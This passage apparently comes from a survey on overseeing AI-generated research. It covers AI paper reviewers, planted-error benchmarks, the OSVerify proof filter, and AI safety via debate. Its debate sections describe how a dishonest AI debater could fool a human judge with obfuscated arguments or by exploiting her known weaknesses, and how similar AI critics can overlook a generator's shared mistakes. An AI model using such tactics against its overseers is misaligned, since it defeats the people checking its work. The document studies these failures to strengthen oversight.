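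The scientists' ratings are also uncertain. Their rating sheets showed which reviews came from AI, and this could have made the scientists harsher or more easily impressed. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time. But they accepted most criticisms, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Human review committees often disagree about whole papers too. The averages over 82 papers deserve more trust than any single verdict on whether a criticism was false.

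About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched none made by the human reviewers. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct and 48% to be fully positive, so roughly one AI criticism in eight was both new and fully positive. The 26% is an estimate, with a margin of error from 16% to 35%, because GPT-5.4 did the matching. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 164 test pairs, and the researchers corrected for its errors.

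Some of the new points came from work that human reviewers rarely do. When reviewing a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the submitted code. It found that a reader could not tell which version of the method the researchers had run. The expert who rated this criticism was impressed and said that checking code regularly would take too much time.

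### Where the AI reviewers went wrong

The scientists also left 260 comments about specific weaknesses of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer did not know the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details of the simulation and curve fitting that an outsider would need to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that physicists at CERN keep them internally and that nobody expects them in the paper. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

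In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that the AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper describes the correction over several lines and gives an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the way AI systems handle long material. When a system has read more than it can hold, it summarises what it has read so far and can lose details. The next most common complaints were that the three AI reviewers repeated each other (28 comments) and that their reviews were vague or wordy (24).

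AI critics help more when an overseer lacks time than when she lacks knowledge. She can refute the claim about air pollution by searching the methods section for the correction. But she couldn't learn from the physics paper that leaving out the fitting details is normal. A referee from another field could check GPT-5.2's report, find it accurate, and reject a sound paper because of it.

### Why several critics are not several independent checks

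One way to find more faults is to use more critics. Three critics that each find half of the faults will together miss only one in eight if their chances of finding any given fault are independent, but the second and third add nothing if all three find the same half.

Kim and colleagues measured how much two reviews of the same paper overlap by pairing every criticism in one with every criticism in the other. They counted a pair as a match if both criticisms were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. When both reviewers were AIs, 21% of pairs matched, compared with 3% when both were human.

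These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the AI reviews were shorter. If two reviewers have three criticisms in common, 19% of the possible pairs match when each reviewer wrote four criticisms (3 of 16), but only 4% match when each wrote nine (3 of 81). Counting the criticisms that only one member of a panel raised is more informative. On panels of three AI reviewers, 3.1 of the 12.7 criticisms per paper (24%) came from only one reviewer, compared with 11.5 of 25.8 (45%) on panels of three human reviewers. The AI reviewers still repeated each other more, though the instruction to list only the most significant problems probably pushed them towards the same ones.

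Another of the study's results gives a rough idea of what the repetition costs. A single AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the fully positive criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three AI reviewers together raised 59.2%. Three independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have raised

1 − (1 − 0.363)³ = 74%,

and two would have raised 59%. By this measure, three AI reviewers were worth about two independent ones. Human reviewers would probably fall short of full independence too, because some faults are easy for everyone to spot and others are hard for everyone.

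An AI reviewer may be most useful as one member of a mostly human panel. Kim and colleagues compared panels by the number of fully positive criticisms that only one member had raised. Panels of three humans and panels of two humans and one AI both produced 3.9 of these per paper, but the mixed panels wrote fewer criticisms overall for authors to read. Panels of three AI reviewers produced only 1.8. This measure puts panels whose members agree at a disadvantage, because it excludes even a serious flaw if two reviewers raise it. Still, the results suggest that a journal can replace one of three human reviewers with an AI and lose little, but that replacing all three would lose many useful criticisms.

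Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a more general reason to doubt that AI critics are independent. They measured how often two language models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed rate of agreement and c_exp is the rate for two independent models with the same accuracies. Take two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they are independent, both will be right 64% of the time, and they will choose the same wrong option about 1% of the time, so c_exp is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 83% of questions, κ is about 0.5. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

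Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models from other developers and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, as measured by κ. Using critics from three different companies therefore does not guarantee three independent checks. The evidence comes from older models and multiple-choice tests, and finding faults in a paper is a different task. Part of the trend could also come from errors in the tests' official answers. If an official answer is wrong and two strong models both give the true one, κ counts this as a shared mistake.

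Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the official answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's answers. So a critic that resembles the generator may overlook the mistakes the generator tends to make.

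### Planted errors in policy papers

Kim and colleagues could compare AI reviewers with human ones, but they could not tell how many faults both missed. Planting errors avoids this problem. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) did this in *Verifying the Verifiers* for studies of how policies such as taxes, subsidies and laws affect people. Their project at the University of Zurich had generated 1,000 such papers with AI between January and April 2026, and they could not afford to have skilled people review them all. They wrote CRED, a codebook of the errors such a paper can contain, and measured how many of these errors different AI systems detect.

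About eighteen months before the September 2026 report, the first models trained to reason at length had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July a model called Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% recall. The lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20% fell more than 400-fold in eight months. A shortage of reviewers' time should soon stop being the main obstacle to finding errors of this kind.

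High recall means little without good precision, since a critic could reach 100% recall by reporting every error in the codebook for every paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision with an expert's help, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The 99% recall of Codex 5.6 Sol therefore has no matching precision figure.

The model may also find fewer than 99% of the errors that AI generators make on their own. The benchmark contains only the kinds of error in the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim is complete. Planted errors may also be easier to find because they clash with the rest of the paper. If someone changes a sample size in one table, the other tables still give the original number. But a generator that misunderstands a tax law may repeat the mistake in the data, the code and the text, so that all three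 agree. And when an AI system plants the errors, as one did for the 713 examples in *FLAWS* (2025), the test may leave out mistakes that AI systems do not recognise as mistakes.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a study from May 2025, used natural errors instead. It collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. No model it tested found more than about 21% of them. That was a little below what models of the time achieved on CRED, but the two sets of papers are too different to compare closely. Today's models would surely do better. Even this collection includes only errors that somebody noticed.

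Papers can also contain several errors, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when they do. Even a small drop in recall can make a critic much less likely to find every error. A critic with a 99% chance of finding each error has a 90% chance of finding all of ten independent errors. If its chance of finding each error falls to 90%, its chance of finding all ten is only 35%.

A critic's recall for natural errors matters most when it finds no errors in a paper. Suppose half of all AI-written papers contain one serious error, and the critic never raises a false alarm. If it catches 99% of the errors, a paper with a clean report has a 1% chance of being wrong. If it catches only half, the chance is 33%. The critic's confidence is not much help in telling high recall from low. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show when a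 paper needs no human review.

A journal could estimate a critic's recall, the share of errors it finds, by having specialists search a random sample of papers without seeing the critic's reports. If they found 20 errors and the critic had reported 15 of them, its estimated recall would be 75%. Its true recall would probably be lower, because the specialists would also miss the errors that are hardest for everyone to see.

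## Filtering AI output so that experts review fewer wrong results

A critic's report saves an expert time on a paper she has already decided to read. When an AI system produces hundreds of candidate results and few are valid, she also needs a way to decide which ones to read. A filter is an AI system that passes some candidates to the experts and rejects the rest.

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The team could not have evaluated answers to all 700, so an AI verifier inside the agent narrowed them to 212 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found that 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a reading of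 the problem that Erdős had not intended. Only 13 solved the intended problem, and eight of those problems already had a solution in the literature.

The mathematicians had to judge about 15 solutions for every one that solved the intended problem. A perfect filter for correctness would have cut this to about five. The slowest part was working out what each problem meant and whether the answer was new, and a filter that only checks logic doesn't help with that.

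Feng and colleagues do not say how many of the 488 answers that never reached the mathematicians were valid solutions. In *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the verifier in a proof-writing system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with it on all 17. But a verifier could achieve this by accepting only the safest proofs and rejecting many valid ones, and *QED* also does not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

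### What a filter costs and saves

A filter's false negative rate (FNR), or false-rejection rate, is the share of valid results it wrongly discards, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid results it correctly rejects. Accuracy combines the two and is misleading when valid results are rare. If 2 of 100 candidates are valid, a filter that rejects everything is 98% accurate but useless, because it discards both valid results. A filter that keeps both and rejects 58 of the 98 invalid ones is only 60% accurate, but it leaves experts 42 candidates to review instead of 100.

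*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different goal, called one-sided verification. The user sets a limit on the false-rejection rate, such as 5%, and the filter rejects as many invalid results as it can within that limit. The idea comes from a 1933 paper on statistical tests by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson.

The saving in experts' time follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid. Out of N candidates, the filter passes pN(1 − FNR) valid ones and (1 − p)N(1 − TNR) invalid ones. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives the candidates that experts read for each valid one kept:

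1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are valid, so p is 2%, and a filter rejects one of them, so the FNR is 5%. With no filter, experts would read 50 candidates for each valid one. On proofs of research problems, Nie and colleagues measured a TNR of 35.9% for a simple filter and 58.0% for their own. With a TNR of 35.9%, the filter passes 19 valid candidates and about 628 invalid ones, so experts read 34 for each valid one. With a TNR of 58.0%, it passes the same 19 and about 412 invalid ones, so experts read 23.

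The limit on false rejections has to be set first because the formula measures only how much experts read and leaves out the valid results that the filter rejects. When Nie and colleagues relaxed the limit to 10%, the simple filter's TNR rose to 48.8%. In the example, experts would then read 29 candidates instead of 34, but they would lose two of the 20 valid results instead of one.

Even a good filter may not be enough when valid results are very rare. If only 2 candidates in 1,000 are valid, experts using the better filter still have to read more than 220 candidates for each valid one. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) expect that human attention won't keep up if AI-written proofs keep flooding the literature.

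### How OSVerify looks for a fatal error

The simple filter is voting, which means asking a model several times whether a solution is right and rejecting the solution if enough of the answers are no. Adding votes soon stops helping, and going from 16 to 64 made no difference on the research problems. More votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model accepts a solution, but a model that overlooks a flaw will probably overlook it in most of the votes.

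Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter. A language model first splits the solution in two at a boundary it picks, then keeps splitting the parts until it reaches a set depth or a part is too small to be worth splitting. At a depth of two, this gives up to seven pieces to examine, namely the whole solution, its two parts and their four smaller parts.

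For each piece, an error proposer reads the problem and the full solution but concentrates on that piece. It lists possible errors and must state where each one is, what is wrong and how it undermines the conclusion. Examining the whole solution can reveal a missing case or a proof of the wrong statement, while examining a small part is more likely to reveal a faulty step.

The proposer tries to miss nothing, so it also reports errors that don't exist. A validator therefore receives one proposed error at a time, again with the problem and the full solution, and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. A substantial error is one that invalidates the solution. OSVerify runs this check 16 times for each proposed error and records how often the validator answers "substantial". The solution's score is the highest share that any of its errors received:

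s = max over all proposed errors e of Pr(the validator calls e substantial).

If three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 15 votes out of 16, the score is 15/16, or about 0.94. OSVerify rejects the solution if its score reaches a threshold t. A lower threshold rejects more invalid solutions and more valid ones.

The maximum suits proofs because one broken step ruins a proof, but it also means that one false alarm can get a valid proof rejected. On one benchmark, OSVerify had to validate an average of 3.4 proposed errors per solution. If the validator wrongly confirmed 2% of the proposed errors that were false, a valid proof with four of these would have about an 8% chance of rejection, which is above the 5% limit.

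Nie and colleagues therefore trained the validator separately, by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors. They counted any error that the proposer reported in a valid solution as a false alarm. Because the proposer can also report false errors in invalid solutions, a copy of the validator with access to the correct answer judged each error reported there five times, and the researchers kept only those it rated as substantial at least three times. When they skipped this step, the trained filter rejected fewer invalid solutions on all three of their benchmarks.

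### Results on benchmarks and research papers

Putnam100 contains 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions, some by people and some by AI, to 20 research problems. Nie and colleagues used weak models as filters to simulate cases where a problem is too hard for the model checking the solutions. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

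| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Voting, 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros arise because a single verdict wrongly rejected more than 5% of valid solutions, so the only way to stay within the limit was to pass every solution. Compared with voting, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions experts would have to read by 46% on average across the three benchmarks, and by 57% with the trained validator. With gpt-5-mini, another weak model, the average cut without training was about 35%.

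The Putnam100 result may be inflated, because all the valid solutions are official ones from the competition's archive and all the invalid ones came from AI models. A filter could therefore improve its score by reacting to differences in style. Training helped most on this benchmark and did not help on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote all the solutions. Nie and colleagues offer another explanation for the lack of improvement on Hard2Verify, which is that the untrained validator was already confirming nearly all the real errors the proposer found there, so training could add little.

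Even the trained filter passed 38% of the invalid research proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a claim may be wrong even if a verifier fails to refute it, so experts still have to read what passes.

With stronger models, OSVerify has also found errors in real research. Nie and colleagues ran it on 11 preprints from a large OpenAI release of AI-written mathematics, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

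This is impressive work for a critic, but a filter that rejected every paper with a nontrivial mistake would have discarded 11 papers whose main conclusions were right. OSVerify avoids this only if its validator can tell repairable mistakes from fatal ones, which depends on the standard it is given. For Hard2Verify, Nie and colleagues told the validator to treat a missing nontrivial argument as substantial, but for FirstProof-Eval the same gap counted as minor if the solution gave a coherent route to the claim. Someone who knows the field has to write this standard before the filter runs.

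Liu (2026), who helped to build OSVerify, describes two more cases in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The first was an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of review by leading AI models found nothing wrong with the draft, but OSVerify found an error and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. In the second manuscript, OSVerify found a major error. An AI model repaired the proof and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. An OSVerify review takes one to five hours. These cases are selected successes, so they do not show how often OSVerify finds errors or raises false alarms.

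Nie and colleagues also paired OSVerify with an AI problem solver to reject failed attempts before anyone read them. The combined system proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects several distant parts of number theory and geometry. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts confirmed them. The filter can therefore accept at least some proofs of new results, but nobody has counted the valid attempts it may have rejected.

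### Setting the threshold without knowing the answers

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds behind the table using the benchmark solutions themselves, whose validity they knew. A user with new results cannot do this. The benchmarks also contained few valid solutions. FirstProof-Eval had 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allowed only one false rejection. A filter that discards 10% of valid proofs on average would still meet that limit about 12% of the time.

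A more realistic test on the Putnam problems set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions before applying it to the benchmark. With a target of at most 5% false rejections, OSVerify rejected 2 of the 50 valid solutions and 45 of the 58 invalid ones. Voting could not reject any solutions, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received unanimous votes against them.

The procedure needs at least 45 known valid examples to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the filter rejects at most 5% of valid results. A filter that rejects 5% of valid results would still pass 45 in a row about 10% of the time (0.95⁴⁵). A 1% limit requires 230 examples. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid proofs, which is too few even for the 5% limit.

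In a new field, finding these valid examples can take a lot of expert time. If 2% of candidates are valid, experts would have to read about 2,250 to find 45. They could not use the filter to speed this up, because it might remove the valid results that it tends to wrongly reject. Taking valid examples from published human work is quicker, but a threshold that suits human proofs may not suit AI-written ones.

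All of these tests were in mathematics, and the maximum-score rule would need changes in other fields. An empirical paper can have a serious weakness and still provide useful evidence, whereas a fatal error invalidates a proof. Kim and colleagues found that most AI criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, so a filter that rejected a paper for one correct and important criticism would discard much of the good science in those journals. Validation may also be harder. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, only about 6% of the best model's reports matched a known error, and many objections to an experiment cannot be settled by rereading the paper.

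### Valid results that look unlike earlier ones

A filter's false-rejection rate is an average over the valid results used to measure it. Suppose one valid result in ten uses an unfamiliar method, and the filter discards half of those and none of the rest. Its overall rate is 5%, which meets the limit, but it loses half of the results that may be most valuable. If the valid examples used to measure the rate all rely on familiar methods, the measured rate will be zero.

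Human referees have a similar weakness. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), by a psychiatrist who submits mathematics papers as an outsider, argues that journals judged unsolicited proofs of famous conjectures by the record of earlier such submissions, without ever really checking them. A referee correctly rejected the psychiatrist's own paper this way, but the same policy would also reject a valid proof from an unlikely source.

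OSVerify is better protected than such a referee because it must identify and confirm a specific error. But its proposer looks for important steps that a competent reader could not fill in by standard methods. A proof that uses a new method is more likely to contain such steps, even when they are sound. Whether the proof passes then depends on the validator, which may be no better at judging the new method than the proposer is.

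Reading a random sample of the rejected candidates works poorly as a safeguard when valid results are rare. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the better filter rejects about 568 invalid ones and one valid one. Experts who read 100 of these have an 18% chance of finding the valid one. It would be more efficient to add known valid results to the candidates, choosing ones that were surprising when they appeared, such as recent proofs with new methods, and count how many the filter rejects. However, this test can only cover kinds of surprise that people have already seen.

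### Directing attention without rejecting anything

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) helps experts choose what to read without discarding any papers. It draws maps and charts of a body of AI-run research. Its case study covers the first 103 papers by FARS, a system that devises ideas, runs experiments and writes papers on its own. FARS produced more than 166 papers in just over 417 hours. An AI review service had scored each paper and described its weaknesses, but about three quarters of the scores fell between 5 and 6, so experts could not easily tell from the scores alone where to start.

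One of the charts is a network of weaknesses, which an AI model extracted from the reviews and the researchers then checked and categorized. A line between two weaknesses shows how many papers had both. Weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and poor statistical validation were all more common in low-scoring papers. Another chart shows that later papers explained their methods better but more often tested them on too narrow a range of tasks. An expert who sees such a pattern can try to correct it in the system that writes the papers, instead of finding the same fault in each one.

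To pick individual papers, AIMC plots novelty against the review score, which it uses as a measure of impact. A paper's novelty is the average of 1/n over its keywords, where n is the number of papers in which a keyword appears. The median of each measure divides the plot into four parts. Experts would start with the papers that are high on both measures. They could also check papers with high novelty and low scores, which would probably include any valid but unusual results that the AI reviewer misunderstood.

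Both measures are crude. A paper can count as novel because it uses an odd name for a familiar idea, and the comparison covers only the other FARS papers. Half of the papers will score above the median even if all of them are bad. Pal and Mueller warn that errors in the AI-written papers and the AI reviews may compound, and domain experts have not yet formally evaluated AIMC. Researchers could test it by giving two groups of experts the same papers and the same number of hours, one group with the maps and the other with a random reading order, and counting how many sound and important papers each group finds.

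## Debate in theory: how a judge can settle a long argument by checking one step

When a critic reports an error, the overseer must decide alone whether the report is right. Debate gives the critic an opponent. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, each replies to the other, and a human judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. Training rewards the winner, so it should favour honest arguments if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

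Suppose one system, the defender, argues that the gene variant doubles the risk of heart failure, and the other, the challenger, argues that it doesn't. The challenger objects that carriers received higher doses of the drug. The defender replies that the analysis adjusts for dose. The challenger answers that the dose column is empty for the six largest hospitals. The debaters have now narrowed their dispute to something the judge can check by opening the file and looking at the column, without evaluating the whole paper.

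### Why two debaters can prove more than one

An AI can convince a judge of some things without an opponent. If a problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently, the AI only has to provide a solution. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give the example of a logical formula with many variables. To prove that the formula can be true, the AI lists a set of variable values that makes it true.

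Other claims have no such short proof. Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win within 200 moves in a chess-like game on a very large board. One winning game doesn't prove this, because Black could have played differently, and a list of White's answers to everything Black might do would be far too long to read. Instead, the AI can play White against another AI, and a judge who knows only the rules can check the final position. If the claim is true, White has a good answer to every move and wins, and if it is false, Black can always avoid losing.

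Questions like this belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates whose length is limited in the same way can settle every problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can only do quick calculations. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

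*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why this works. A machine with 100 bits of memory can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so a calculation on it can run for about 10³⁰ steps before it repeats itself. The defender writes down the state the machine reaches halfway through. The challenger picks the half it considers wrong, the defender writes down the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it. If the defender lied about the final result, at least one half must be wrong whichever midpoint it gives, so a challenger that always picks a wrong half will win.

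### Cross-examination

In cross-examination, the defender writes out the whole calculation at once and the challenger points directly to the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. Both debaters and the judge know how the gates connect. Suppose the defender claims the circuit's final output is 0.

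1. The defender writes down the output of every gate.
2. The challenger either accepts this record or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. It can also point to the final gate if the defender wrote a 1 there, which contradicts the defender's own claim.
3. The judge reads which gate the challenger chose, the output that the defender wrote for it and its two inputs. If the gate is wrong, the challenger wins. If it is right, the defender wins, unless it is the final gate and its output is 1.

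An honest defender cannot lose, because a correct record contains no faulty gate. A record that ends in the wrong answer must contain at least one, because if every gate's output followed from its inputs, the final output would be right. A challenger that can find a faulty gate will therefore win.

To identify one gate among s, the judge has to read log₂(s) bits. She reads three more for the gate's output and its inputs, so the total is at most

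log₂(s) + 3.

For a calculation of a million steps, 20 bits are enough to identify the gate, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge therefore reads at most 23 bits in total. Each extra bit doubles the number of gates she can tell apart, so for a trillion steps she reads at most 43 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read. They also extended the method to debates in which the judge would have to study a long transcript to decide who won. The defender writes out the calculation the judge would use to reach her verdict, and the challenger points to one step in it. As a result, for every problem that efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, a number that grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length n. Conversely, they proved that efficient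 debate can decide any problem that a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits, if the judge may also use some fixed extra information for each input length.

For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20, however complex the problem is. But 20 is the minimum for problems where every input bit can matter. If a judge reads only 19 bits and chooses each based on what she has read so far, there are fewer than 2¹⁹ bits (about 524,000) that she might read, so she could never see the rest of the million. Choosing bits at random would lower the minimum by at most about three, even if she could be wrong a third of the time. Harder problems can take more than 20 queries. If the number of steps is the cube of the input length, or 10¹⁸, the formula gives 63 bits, which is about as much data as eight typed letters.

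### Bits are not minutes

The judge can check an AND gate in a second, but a debate about the heart-failure paper might come down to whether one hospital's dose records are reliable. Her answer would still be a single bit, though she might need a month of telephone calls to reach it. The count also excludes the work of the debaters, who have to write and search a record of a million values.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the circuit in advance. This is reasonable for a calculation, since the program determines the steps. But there is no agreed procedure for getting from hospital records to a conclusion about a gene, and two competent epidemiologists might disagree about the steps.

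Even when the steps are clear, the judge has to be right about the one she checks. Because the debaters choose that step, she may be likely to misjudge it even if she rarely makes mistakes. Suppose she misjudges only one step in 10,000. A record of a million steps then contains about 100 that she would get wrong. A dishonest challenger that knows her weaknesses can point to one of these and defeat a correct record. A dishonest defender can put its error where she is likely to overlook it.

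*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists three things debate needs besides a good protocol. People must give good judgements, and developers need some guarantee that training explores enough possible strategies. Debate also needs a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described and named in 2020.

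### Obfuscated arguments

The theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can find any error that exists. Real debaters miss errors, and Barnes saw the consequences when she ran debates between people at OpenAI. Irving, who had hired her, described this work in an interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026.

Pairs of people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found weaknesses in the rules, fixed them and ran more debates, until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win by presenting a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could say that there was probably a mistake but could not find it. The dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a real flaw could point it out.

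Suppose an argument has 100 steps that look equally plausible, and exactly one is false. The challenger recognises from experience that the conclusion is wrong, but it can only guess which step is false, so it will be right one time in 100. If the judge started out 50% confident in the conclusion, and the challenger would fail 99% of the time against a flawed argument and always against a sound one, its failure should raise her confidence only to 50.3%. But the rules of cross-examination require her to award the win to the defender.

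A debater can know that an error exists without being able to find it. In mathematics, for example, a computer can quickly test whether a 600-digit number is prime, but if it isn't, finding its factors can be impractical with any published method. Suppose a defender claims that such a number is prime. The defender divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. The challenger runs the test and learns that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one.

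In this case the challenger can win by explaining the test to the judge instead. A challenger whose doubt comes from experience can't do this. After seeing thousands of medical analyses, an AI might recognise that a doubled risk is implausibly large. That is good evidence that the paper is wrong, but if the AI can't tell which of 300 decisions about the data produced the result, it has no evidence that the judge can check.

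Irving told 80,000 Hours that an AI may be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at finding the evidence against it, even when the evidence against it would be decisive. Training that rewards convincing people would then encourage the AI to look for such claims. He said this problem could affect every method of scalable oversight once AI systems are too capable for people to supervise reliably. He thought the problem likely but not certain, and said there was no good solution yet.

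### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, partly solves this problem by changing the rules so that the challenger no longer has to find the false step. The defender, now called the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The challenger, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the debate continues until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

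In the 100-step argument, if the estimator assigns each step a 99% probability and treats the steps as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without rejecting any particular step. To win, the prover has to show that one of the probabilities is too low. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't judge any given step better than the estimator can, so it has no reliable way to do this.

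The same example shows how the method can fail. If the estimator had given each step a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them are true would be 90%, and it would have accepted the conclusion. Few people or AI systems can tell whether a claim is 99% or 99.9% likely, yet the verdict depends on the difference. The guarantee therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the answer to the larger one.

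*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the wrong side can still win on some of them. And although the estimator can beat any dishonest prover, its winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what that prover does, which makes the estimator harder to train.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

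In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same stable arguments and removes both limits. The defender again divides its claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. The challenger can then dispute one of these or object that the argument is too sensitive to errors. If the objection is justified, the defender loses.

The main example is a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the defender says that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet that standard, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of finding a false statement. After ten independent picks, the chance of having found at least one is about 95%.

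Suppose the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single mistake would overturn the majority, so the challenger may have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol lets the challenger object instead that the argument is too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure this by fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each smaller claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights of all the claims. With 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. A challenger that picks claims in proportion to their weights has a chance of at least 1/ρ of finding a false one.

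If the debaters keep dividing each claim, the challenger has to pick correctly at every level. Its chance of doing so over d levels falls to 1/ρᵈ.

| Argument | Errors that would overturn it | ρ | Chance of finding the error, one level | Chance of finding the error, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
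| A chain of 100 steps, all necessary | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With the stable argument, a challenger needs about 175 attempts for a 95% chance of success at three levels. This is feasible for an AI, and much less work than checking all 970,299 of the smallest claims. With the 50-paper argument, the challenger needs about 375,000 attempts.

Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no knowledge of how they reach them. All earlier theory of debate treated human judgement this way. Better rules of the same kind therefore won't fix an argument that depends on too many fragile steps. Progress would require protocols that use some knowledge of how people judge, or a different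 argument for the same conclusion.

### Whether scientific arguments are stable enough

Li and colleagues consider their restriction natural, because people should already be suspicious of an argument if every step relies on imprecise human judgement and one wrong step would overturn the conclusion. Some scientific conclusions easily meet the restriction. For example, the case that smoking causes lung cancer draws on population studies, animal experiments and chemistry, and would still hold without many of the individual studies.

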